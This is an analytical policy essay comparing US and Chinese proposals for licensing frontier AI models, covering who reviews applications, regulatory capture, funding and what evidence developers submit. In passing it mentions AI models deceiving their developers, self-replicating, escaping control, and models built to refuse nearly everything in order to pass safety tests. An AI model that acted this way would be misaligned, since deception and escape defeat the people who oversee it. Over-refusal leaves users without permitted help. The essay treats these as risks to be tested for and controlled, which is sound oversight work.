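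Drawing the panel at random makes it hard for a company to lobby its judges in advance, and hard for the agency to send a favoured applicant to friendly ones. It also adds luck. If four of the agency's 12 judges would approve a borderline application and eight would refuse it, 52 of the 220 possible three-judge panels have at least two judges in favour, so under majority voting the application succeeds about 24% of the time. If the company can reapply once to a fresh panel after a refusal, its overall chance of approval rises to about 42%. thezvi raised the problems of randomness and resubmission, and doubted that panels marking applications pass or fail would encourage developers to cooperate with the agency. Random selection also doesn't correct for bias in the pool of judges, which the Administrator chooses.

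RAAIA has the strictest rules on conflicts of interest. Nobody in a senior post could own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. After leaving, senior officials could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Ordinary federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for only one year. thezvi worried about the revolving door but also feared that these limits were too harsh. They would exclude many people because the field is so young. A candidate for a senior post at the bill's launch in April 2024 would have had to leave the frontier developers by April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

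To make up for this, the agency could hire faster than usual and offer many of its staff 150% of base pay. Even at the top grade of the 2024 federal scale, that comes to less than $300,000 a year, well below what experienced researchers at the leading companies earned. The agency would probably have had to recruit academics, people from non-profit testing groups, and engineers willing to take a pay cut.

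The four senators who wrote to their colleagues in April 2024 did not commit themselves to a reviewer. Their proposal, which a policy archive reproduces as AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), lists four possibilities:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security
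- the Commerce Department, working through its standards institute (NIST) and its export-control bureau
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, has some of the world's fastest computers and is used to handling classified information
- a new agency, on the ground that frontier models do not fit neatly within any existing agency's responsibilities

Whichever body Congress chose to review the applications, the senators wanted it staffed by skilled AI scientists and engineers and by specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber security, who could come on loan from other agencies.

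By December the senators had chosen the Commerce Department and added some elements of the CFIUS model. S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill, would give the department 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The President would appoint its head, the Under Secretary, with the Senate's consent. The Under Secretary would need experience and expertise in national security but not in AI. The office's staff as a whole would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

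The office would coordinate its work with eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Each agency would have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. Borrowing staff is a cheap way to get people who already have security clearances and know how weapons are made. But their careers would still depend on their home agencies, and some would leave soon after learning to evaluate a model.

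The Under Secretary could also appoint up to 50 people outside Title 5, the part of federal law that governs civil service hiring, pay and dismissal. The office could therefore hire engineers quickly and pay them more than the usual scale allows. It could also dismiss them without the usual protections, which matters if they have to recommend against releasing a model that the administration likes. Unlike RAAIA, the section of the bill that creates the office puts no limits on staff coming from AI companies or going to them.

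| Proposal | Reviewer | Place in government | Who chooses the head | Main source of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley | Independent oversight body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| RAAIA | Panels of three judges | New agency | President and Senate | Private technical evaluators and better-paid staff |
| S. 5616 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office | Commerce Department | President and Senate | Staff on loan and up to 50 special appointments |

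### A new agency or an existing one

A new agency has to find lawyers, offices, payroll and people who know how to write a regulation while applications are arriving, whereas an existing department already has them. thezvi asked someone who knows how bills and government work to read RAAIA, and that reader's one big objection was to the new agency. The reader thought an existing agency would better handle the administrative, managerial and enforcement work, and the need for expertise. thezvi found this plausible but thought a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop its own culture, and he left the question open.

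The history of nuclear power supports having a separate agency review applications. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety, and critics complained that it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The promotional work went to another body, which soon became part of the Energy Department. The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict, since its main purpose is to help American business grow.

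Even so, most later proposals would give the job to existing departments. In September 2025, two years after calling for an independent body, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers take part in a testing programme run by the Energy Department. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would give the Energy Secretary 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, rather than create a permanent licence straight away. The plan would cover risks such as self-replication and scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own), and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements.

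Like Belfield's staged scheme, this would give officials some experience before anyone had to rule on an application. The Energy Department is also a strong choice for nuclear risks, because properly testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires people who are allowed to know how to design one. It has less of an advantage on other risks. The main weakness is the timetable, since 360 days is short for setting up a programme, testing several models and learning from the results. The department would also be advising Congress on whether to give more power to a body like itself.

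New York's RAISE Act, which requires transparency and incident reports but no licence, gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That department already licenses and examines banks and insurers, so the new office can draw on its experience of inspecting companies, though it would still have to hire people who understand AI.

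In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have kept administration within the Department of Commerce but changed the official in charge. Their June 2026 draft made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, the lead administrator (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, the following month, gave the rulemaking to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom Trahan's office describes as an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary in S. 5616 would have needed Senate confirmation, where senators could have asked about ties to the industry and attitudes to risk.

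A new administration can change an office inside a department, as it did with CAISI. The office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name. Congress can protect an office by writing its duties into law, but the department still controls much of its daily work.

### Officials or private auditors

Under the 2024 version of RAAIA, private evaluators would advise the judges. The Center for AI Policy's revised model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, would give outsiders a much larger role (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Independent auditors would test a frontier system and certify that its safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The agency would also have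 its own experts to follow trends in AI. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the aim as "putting a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems".

Review by private auditors is easier to staff because they can pay market salaries, and the government needs only enough experts to tell a good audit from a bad one. The FRONTIER Act uses licensed private verifiers for similar reasons, and Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises their expertise and capacity. Outside testers have already done serious work on frontier models, including METR's investigation of the July 2026 breach.

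In financial auditing, the client usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. AI auditors would have an even stronger incentive, because they would have few possible clients. The 2025 bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, so only a handful of companies would need an audit. An audit firm with five possible customers would risk losing much of its business if it failed one. The agency could partly solve this problem by assigning auditors itself, perhaps at random as RAAIA does with judges, and charging the developer a fixed fee.

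In aircraft certification, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf, because they know the design and the agency has too few engineers. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The House committee that investigated the two crashes concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and overseen it too weakly. The independent auditors in the 2025 bill would be better placed than Boeing's employees because they would not work for the developer. But an agency that relies on other people's tests for years can lose the ability to recognize poor ones.

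Some tests also need information that only the government has. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence. OpenAI has an interest in who regulates it, and companies may find one federal tester easier to deal with than several state ones, but the point is correct. An auditor without a security clearance can check whether a model refuses to discuss nuclear weapons, but would have much more trouble checking whether the model's answers were right.

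A sensible division would give officials the tests that involve secrets and give outside auditors most of the rest, such as inspecting a company's security or trying to get past a model's refusals. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary would instead design the evaluation and could ask for more material, but the developers would do the testing. This would save the office a lot of work, but developers could make a weak effort to find their own models' dangerous abilities.

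### A vote in Congress

One proposal would have Congress review the largest AI companies. On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published her National AI Charter Act, a framework rather than an introduced bill, which would require AI companies to have a public charter to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve any company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would need fresh approval every ten years.

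The Authority would also manage federal testing. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, so the proposal licenses both the company and the product. Government officials and certified non-profits could keep testing systems in use. Charter fees would pay for the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. The charter conditions go well beyond safety and include union seats on company boards and a ban on owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

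The case for involving Congress is that these companies may become powerful enough that voters should have a say in whether they operate, and that an elected body has more right to make that judgement than an Under Secretary. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework and compared AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public terms.

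Congress doesn't vote on any of those businesses individually, however. The Comptroller of the Currency, an official in the Treasury Department, charters national banks, and specialist agencies review drugs and reactors. American state legislatures once granted corporate charters one at a time, and the practice became notorious for favouritism and bribery. During the nineteenth century most states replaced it with general laws that let any qualifying business incorporate. A vote on one AI company's charter would attract heavy lobbying from that company and its rivals, and members who took campaign money from either side would be voting on it.

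The threshold is also low for this industry. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in June 2024, reportedly reached a $5 billion valuation within three months, before it had a product. Congress could face dozens of such votes, but it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has little technical staff of its own. Jayapal's framework would work better if Congress set the terms of a charter and the Authority decided which companies met them, regardless of valuation. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it isn't clear how many businesses would have to apply.

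### One regulator or several

If every state could refuse a licence, the strictest state would have a great deal of influence over what the rest of the country could use, since companies often prefer to sell one version of a model everywhere. Having one federal body issue licences avoids this problem, and states can still help enforce the law by suing companies that break the licence terms. The Blumenthal–Hawley suggestion of shared enforcement seems to refer to this arrangement.

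Under the Trahan–Obernolte draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive all the non-public information that developers supply, and would share enforcement with the federal Attorney General. Trahan's office said this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". If a federal administration lost interest in enforcing the law, a state could enforce it using evidence it already had.

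That protection had a major weakness. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that under the discussion draft, the federal government could freeze and override a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration that wanted to protect a company could then file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Rules like this prevent a company from facing contradictory orders, but states could provide a real check only if they could continue their cases when the federal one stalled. Jayapal's framework would give states more power, letting them enforce the federal requirements and adopt stricter protections of their own.

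Inside the federal government, having several reviewers mainly helps with expertise, because no single agency employs the best people on pathogens, reactors, hacking and machine learning. An interagency committee like CFIUS brings them together, but its members have other jobs, and a disagreement between departments can hold up a decision. Under S. 5616, an Under Secretary would make the decision and include other agencies in a review when he or she thought it appropriate. This is a reasonable compromise, but a hurried or unsympathetic Under Secretary might rarely include them.

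### Staff and money

Existing safety regulators are much larger than anything in these proposals. In 2024 the FDA had roughly 18,000 staff and a budget of about $7 billion, nearly half of it from fees that companies pay. The NRC had almost 3,000 staff and a little under $1 billion. The FAA had about 45,000 staff, most of them in air traffic control and more than 7,000 in its aviation safety branch. Congress allowed the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, up to $10 million that year, about a hundredth of the NRC's budget.

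These totals exaggerate the gap, because the other agencies have far more to regulate. The FDA oversees food, medical devices and thousands of existing drugs as well as new ones, and the NRC inspects about 90 working reactors. An AI regulator might have very few applicants. If five companies each released two frontier models a year, S. 5616's office would receive ten notices. With 50 special appointments and eight people on loan, it could put five or six people on each model, even if every review took the whole year. It could do useful work at that size, provided the staff were good and Congress paid for them. The bill authorises funding, but this only permits spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

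RAAIA's agency would need to be much larger. The same ten models could each require all four of its permits, which would mean 40 applications, not counting those for later changes to models or data centre expansions. The agency would also receive monthly test results from every developer in the medium-concern tier, track advanced chips and update its own rules. According to thezvi, the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to review applications on time. Application fees would bring in some money, but there would be exemptions for research, open-source and fast-track systems.

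Fees also affect an agency's independence. They can spare it from asking Congress for money every year, when a hostile committee could cut its funding. But an agency that depends on fees from a few large companies will worry about losing one of those companies. A levy on each company's AI spending, set in law and owed whether or not the company applies for anything, would leave the agency less dependent on pleasing its applicants.

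### Capture by the industry and by the White House

Conflict-of-interest rules address only part of the problem of capture. A reviewer who owns no shares and has never worked for a developer may still rely on developers for information, meet mostly their staff and come to share their view of what is reasonable. With so few applicants, officials would know the companies' staff well. RAAIA's limits cover senior officials, so they may not apply to the private evaluators who advise its judges, although those evaluators might influence the result more than anyone.

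Jules Robins, the volunteer reader of RAAIA, pointed to a safeguard in the bill that gives a second official legal standing to challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough. In most licensing systems, only disappointed applicants appeal, so appeals push regulators only toward leniency. Robins also worried that confidentiality rules could hinder the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, another of the bill's checks. He thought the scheme would still rely heavily on top officials who believed in its purpose.

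Other critics fear that a regulator would refuse too many applications. A commenter on thezvi's review argued that the FDA kills nearly all dramatic drug innovation and that the NRC did the same to nuclear power for decades. The claim about drugs is too strong, since the FDA approved 50 novel ones in 2024. The nuclear example is better, because the NRC approved no new reactor construction between its early years and 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity were also responsible. Officials have an incentive to refuse, because people blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notice a useful product they delayed. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not correct this, and might make it worse by excluding people who have built the systems under review.

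In 2023 and 2024, discussion of capture was mostly about industry. Events in 2026 have made political control look at least as serious. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reported that the administration had finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers that month, under an executive order from June, but had declined to publish it. It called the arrangement a licensing system and argued that the administration had used export controls to punish Anthropic, so other developers could hardly treat the framework as voluntary. Both organisations want different policies from the administration's, and the criteria are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials stopped any model for a good reason. A company whose model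 was stopped can't tell either, and has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the White House.

A statute would improve on this by naming the reviewer and stating what the reviewer may consider. It would be less effective at keeping the President out. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has held that a president may dismiss the sole head of an executive agency at will. That would apply to RAAIA's Administrator, and an Under Secretary has even less protection. The NRC divides power among five commissioners with staggered terms, no more than three from one party, but President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025. RAAIA's bans on shares and recent industry jobs would not protect an Administrator from presidential pressure over a particular company. S. 5616 would require annual reports to Congress on the number of reviews and their outcomes. These might reveal that one company was repeatedly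 refused, but they could arrive up to a year too late to help it.

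## What evidence developers would have to submit

A statute that names the reviewer should also list the evidence a developer must submit, or officials could ask one company for far more than another. The 2023 and 2024 proposals include three kinds of evidence. A developer can show that it runs certain programmes, such as one for testing models before release. It can also submit the results of prescribed tests on the model, or make a reasoned argument that the model is safe, supported by test results and company practices.

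In general, the evidence that is easiest for an official to check reveals the least about the model. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework relies on developers' programmes, and S. 5616 relies on a government-designed test. RAAIA would require detailed plans, some of which amount to an argument that the model is safe. *Certified Safe* combines tests with safety arguments, and three academic papers from 2024 give priority to the arguments.

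### Programmes

The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office would make a licence depend on four programmes but does not define them. If their names carry the usual meanings, a company would need a way to decide which risks matter and who handles them, a testing routine, rules on where its training data comes from, and a procedure for telling the authority when something goes wrong.

An inspector can check most of this by reading the company's manuals, interviewing staff and following one past incident through the files. But the outline only requires the developer to maintain the programmes. It doesn't require any model to pass a test. A developer could run an excellent testing programme, discover that its new model is good at designing pathogens, record the finding and release the model anyway without breaking the conditions as written. The oversight body would surely object, but the outline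 contains no standard for it to apply.

The senators also wanted developers to disclose a model's limitations, accuracy and safety to users and business customers, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate its performance. Those duties would produce evidence about the model itself, but the outline does not make the licence depend on them.

A regulator would also need a way to tell a good safety programme from a bad one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F by a reviewer, for judging the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. When it appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, and another 13 companies had said they would. A good grade shows that a company has written a sensible framework, but the reviewer still has to find out whether its staff follow it.

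*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends auditing the whole organisation, including its internal deployment, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. It also proposes a scale of assurance levels setting out what an audit of a given depth can and cannot establish. With such a scale, a licensing official could avoid treating a light paperwork check as proof that a model is safe. Evidence about the company is most valuable on questions that model tests cannot answer, such as how easily a thief could copy the model's weights.

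### The baseline test in S. 5616

S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill, would give the Under Secretary a year from enactment to design an evaluation that developers would run on their own models before deployment. The evaluation would have to assess whether a model can produce outputs that increase chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline. The bill defines the baseline as a measure of a person's ability to create such a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

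Measuring the increase is sensible because a good library already contains a lot of dangerous information, and a model that only repeats a textbook adds little risk. But the definition leaves the Under Secretary with hard choices, because "a person" could be a teenager with a grudge or a trained virologist. The teenager starts with almost no chance of success, so a model could help a great deal and still leave the teenager far from a working weapon, while the virologist might need help with only one difficult step.

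The baseline also shifts as smaller models improve, because it includes every model below the bill's compute limit. As people become able to achieve more without a covered model, the measured increase from a new one shrinks, even if it is just as dangerous as its predecessor. The baseline excludes all models above the limit, so a developer could not justify releasing one by arguing that a rival's covered model already gives the same help.

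Measuring the increase properly takes a large experiment. Testers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they have to use a harmless equivalent, such as growing a virus that does not infect people. Suppose 10% of volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 20% succeed with the model's help. With 40 people in each group, the testers would expect four successes against eight, a gap that could easily be chance. They would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Developers would much prefer written questions, which a model can answer in an afternoon, but those test knowledge and reveal little about whether someone could apply that knowledge in a laboratory.

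The Under Secretary would also write standard rubrics for deciding whether a model has "sufficient safeguards" against producing dangerous outputs. A very knowledgeable model could therefore still do well if it reliably refused to produce them. The evaluation would have to be able to examine the model's training data and weights as well as its answers to questions.

The bill expressly bars the Under Secretary from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. Officials could not require a test for a model's tendency to deceive its developer, for instance, unless they found a way to treat this as a cyber risk. The limit makes the test easier to design and harder to extend into political questions such as bias. But it also excludes the danger Altman mentioned to senators in 2023, that a model could copy itself and escape, except where that involves hacking.

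### RAAIA's plans and rubrics

RAAIA would consider a much wider range of evidence. Its agency would score each application against rubrics, which thezvi summarises from the bill. The factors differ for each of the four permits.

| Permit | What the agency would score |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Checks on customers' identity; cybersecurity; protection against physical theft |
| Possession of weights | Checks on customers' identity; protection against theft; limiting access to permit holders; how dangerous the weights are |
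| Training | Intended maximum capabilities and why they are safe; a theory predicting how they will develop; a plan for surprises, including a full halt; a compute limit and schedule; protection against escape; who receives information and when; detection of unauthorised access |
| Deployment | Evidence of "robust alignment"; traceability; controls on use in countries without adequate AI laws; control of later modifications; monitoring and shutdown; danger of the system advancing AI, surviving on its own or replicating; danger of catastrophes such as biological or cyber attacks |

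For every permit, the agency would also consider the applicant's plans for liability insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its resources and reputation. The agency could require outside evaluations, attempts by hired experts to break into the system, watermarks and insurance. It would have to explain why it left out any precaution on the bill's list.

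For training, a developer has to say how capable it wants the system to be and give a theory of how it will get there, so staff can tell when something unexpected has happened and carry out the plan to halt. Without a prediction, almost any result can seem normal afterwards. But nobody has a very good theory. Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error from its compute fairly accurately, but they can't tell from a lower error which skills the model will have. A new company would also have no record of forecasts to show.

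Evaluators at least know how to begin testing for some of the deployment factors, namely self-replication and help with weapons. They can put a model in a closed network and see whether it copies itself. Robust alignment is much harder to demonstrate, because testers can try only a small share of the situations a model will meet. Open-weight models would score badly on traceability and shutdown in particular, because the developer cannot track or recall the copies.

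thezvi called the rubrics "a great start" and was impressed that the training list included escape. He objected to treating so many of the items as matters of degree. He wanted more fixed requirements, because a company could spend a fortune preparing an application without knowing what would be enough. There is also a gap between having a good plan and carrying it out. The training factors describe what a developer intends to do before it has done any of it, so the agency would need to come back during training to see whether it had kept its promises.

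For RAAIA's highest class of systems, the evidence could include a mathematical proof of robust alignment. Researchers have proved that some software matches its specification. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. It relied on an exact description of what seL4 was supposed to do, and nobody has written an equivalent description of what a developer intends from a model that answers questions on any subject. A proof might cover something narrower, such as the software that keeps a model off the internet. Because a proof of alignment would be only one factor among many, including it would have almost no effect until the mathematics improves.

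### One model through *Certified Safe*

Salvador's scheme covers how officials would obtain evidence and what it should contain. For example, the developer of a hypothetical chatbot called Alder wants to sell access to the public through a website and to companies that will build it into their own software.

The process begins with informal talks and a report of how much compute the developer plans to use. Alder will take 3 × 10^26 operations. Salvador's summary gives no figure for the threshold, but the detailed procedure in *Certified Safe* adopts the 10^26 limit from President Biden's executive order, so Alder is covered. Officials could also apply the process to a model slightly below the limit, or one with an unusual design.

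The developer then applies for a training authorisation. It has to describe Alder's design and training data, where it will deploy the model, how much compute each stage of training will use, and how it will protect the weights. It also has to predict how Alder will perform at checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. For example, it might predict a score between 45% and 55% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting at the halfway point.

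A board of independent experts and senior officials examines the developer's predictions of the model's capabilities and decides which precautions are required. The precautions must include a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected. The developer has a reason to be honest, because an overestimate means paying for unnecessary security and an underestimate risks a pause in the middle of an expensive training run. Training can begin once the board is satisfied.

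At the halfway checkpoint, Alder scores 70%. Salvador accepts that the developer may not be able to explain the score, but the developer must revise its later predictions and persuade the board that continuing is safe. It may also have to improve its security. The board can pause training if it would not have authorised the run had it known what it knows now. Salvador's extreme case is a model that matches the best in the world after a third of its training.

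During training, the regulator and the developer draw up a certification basis, the list of requirements Alder must meet before release. This approach is modeled on aviation, where requirements can be very exact. For example, a two-engine airliner must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Unusual designs must meet extra requirements, called special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. If Alder proves able to browse the web unaided at a checkpoint, officials might add a condition that it obey the files website owners use to restrict automated visitors.

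The developer then writes a plan with an experiment for each requirement. Part of Alder's plan might read as follows.

| Requirement | Experiment | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alder does not noticeably improve a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus | Volunteers with and without Alder try to grow a harmless one | Difference below an agreed limit |
| Alder rarely gives answers that rely on stereotypes | A standard set of questions about social groups | Biased answers below an agreed rate |
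| Alder respects website owners' limits | Alder completes tasks on copies of real websites | No forbidden pages opened |

After training, the developer runs the experiments. It has to use techniques that bring out the model's worst behaviour, because a casual test can miss what a determined user would find. If customers will be able to fine-tune Alder, for example, the tests should include versions fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Officials can watch some experiments, repeat a sample not disclosed in advance, and add their own private tests. They also have full access to the trained model.

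If the volunteers who use Alder do too well at growing the virus, the board can ask for more experiments or a better argument, or conclude that Alder does not meet the requirement. The developer could then retrain the model and repeat much of the testing. It might be quicker to change the planned deployment, perhaps by offering Alder's biology abilities only to vetted laboratories.

Once the board finds that Alder meets every requirement, it considers the evidence as a whole and issues a model deployment card. The card states who may use Alder and under what conditions, and makes any other deployment illegal. It comes with instructions for continued safety, which require the developer to report incidents, accept inspections and retest the model as people find new ways to increase what it can do.

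One important advantage of this design over a single government test is that officials write the requirements after seeing what the model can do at its checkpoints, so they can respond to a surprise. They also settle the requirements before the final results arrive, which makes it harder for a developer to get them changed to suit the results. The main danger is that the developer could negotiate a plan that is too easy, since it writes the plan for its own tests and will know more about the model than the officials who review it. S. 5616 avoids this by having the government design the evaluation.

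Salvador calls the lack of a complete list of requirements and of reliable experiments "deep" challenges, meaning that his scheme cannot succeed without much more work on them. The list is hard to complete because someone has to think of each failure first. For example, the FAA requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit because someone imagined that both pilots might collapse. Decades of flying have helped engineers imagine such failures, but AI regulators have only a few years of experience. They may assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible, or miss failures caused by the interaction of two systems that each passed its own test.

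According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed an FAA-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. Salvador's two problems matter more under Anthropic's proposal, because a bad test could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

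### Making a safety case

Some of Alder's requirements cannot be reduced to a score. For these, *Certified Safe* suggests goal structuring notation, a format engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The developer draws a tree with the main claim at the top, divides the claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each.

*Safety Cases* (March 2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, describes how a developer could make the case that an AI system is safe. The developer first defines the setting in which it will use the system and the outcomes it must prevent. It then divides the whole setup, including the people and software around the model, into parts and considers how those parts could cause the outcomes, first individually and then in combination.

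The paper describes four types of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tries, or that controls such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it. It can also argue that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has already shown to be credible. The failed virus experiment has ruled out the inability argument on biology for Alder, so the developer would have to argue from its controls. As models become more capable, developers will have to move towards the later arguments, which are much harder to support.

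Clymer and his colleagues also suggest attaching probabilities to the claims and combining them. *Certified Safe* gives the example of 99.7% confidence in a single claim. If a safety case needs ten such claims and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 0.997^10, or about 97%. American rules for commercial rocket launches allow at most 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. Launch risk estimates come from well-understood physics, whereas an AI developer's 99.7% would be largely a matter of judgement. Salvador thinks a regulator might do without such precision by requiring developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

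A developer's safety case is also advocacy, written by people who want to release the model. Clymer and his colleagues therefore recommend that regulators read it alongside a "risk case", in which someone else argues that the system is dangerous. This would be particularly useful for a small agency, whose staff might otherwise consider the problem only as the developer presents it.

*Affirmative Safety*, published in April 2024 by Akash Wasil, Clymer and four others, proposes that the regulator set limits on particular risks and the developer show that it stays below them. Developers could submit evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. They could also cite the programmes in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework to support an argument about a particular model, which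 is a better use of those programmes than making them a licence condition on their own.

The idea reached a wider audience in May 2024, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in *Science*. They wanted frontier developers to carry the burden of proof and to make safety cases, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. They also said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. The short article does not specify what an application should contain, but it shows that support for the approach extended well beyond a few policy specialists.

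### Principles or detailed rules

A rule such as "two named employees must approve every copy of the weights" tells a developer exactly what to do, and officials can check compliance in a few minutes. A principle such as "keep the model's weights safe from thieves" covers dangers that its author never considered, but two inspectors may disagree about whether a developer has complied.

Salvador wants requirements to be as specific and quantitative as possible, but he advises regulators to start closer to general principles while they are inexperienced and models are poorly understood. He warns that a very specific list can give an illusion of safety while leaving out something important. The regulator would turn the principles into specific rules as it learned which tests work.

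Detailed rules are also easier to game. Volkswagen put software into 11 million vehicles that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. The test followed a precise procedure, which helped the company to recognise it. thezvi argued that restraining a developer determined to evade technical rules would require making them much stricter for everyone. But he was uneasy about giving officials discretion, because they could use it to favour insiders or punish a company they disliked. After the complaints in 2026 about releases being blocked on secret criteria, that concern deserves more weight than it might have seemed to in 2024.

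The FAA sets binding requirements and publishes advisory circulars that describe one acceptable way to show compliance with some of them. An AI regulator could do the same, so that developers who followed the published method would know the regulator accepts it. When a test became obsolete, the regulator could revise the circular without rewriting the requirement.

Much of the law on protecting model weights could consist of detailed rules from the start, because security engineers have decades of experience in protecting valuable files. Nobody has comparable experience of measuring whether a model might deceive its developer, so a detailed rule on that would probably be wrong within a year.

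### China's filing requirements

China has gone furthest in expressing such requirements as numbers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

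A filing is formally only a registration, but in practice providers wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept it before they launch, so it works much like a deployment licence. The regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so, much like S. 5616, they do not cover training or internal use.

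A technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set numerical thresholds. The provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. From a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse, it had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The standard also limited how much harmful material the training data could contain. A national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025.

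The provider also asks the model at least 300 harmless questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. None of the American proposals has an equivalent. The limit on refusals is a good idea because the simplest way to pass a safety test is to build a model that refuses nearly everything, and a regulator that measures only harmful answers will encourage this.

Most of the 31 risks concern content, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including threats to state power. The standard lists dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons only as long-term concerns for providers to keep in mind, and requires no test for them. The pass mark suits content risks better than it would suit the American proposals. Objectionable answers to one question in ten may embarrass the authorities, but a model that gives usable instructions for a nerve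 agent one time in ten has no meaningful safeguard, because the user can ask again.

China's experience shows that a government can process hundreds of applications using fixed tests, and that companies will build testing teams to pass them. It provides much less evidence about whether such tests prevent catastrophes, because the standard barely covers catastrophic risks.

### Why passing a test may not show safety

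A model that passes a safety test perfectly can still give many dangerous answers in use. If it answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a single dangerous answer, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a rate just under that, a service that handles 10 million questions a day would give almost 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what people will ask, but an attacker will keep trying different wordings until one works.

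A low score on a test of ability shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and a more skilful tester might get more. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) found that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do or to predict how it will behave in use. This is a particular problem for a developer arguing that its model is unable to cause harm, because better prompts or software released months later may give the same model abilities it did not show in the tests.

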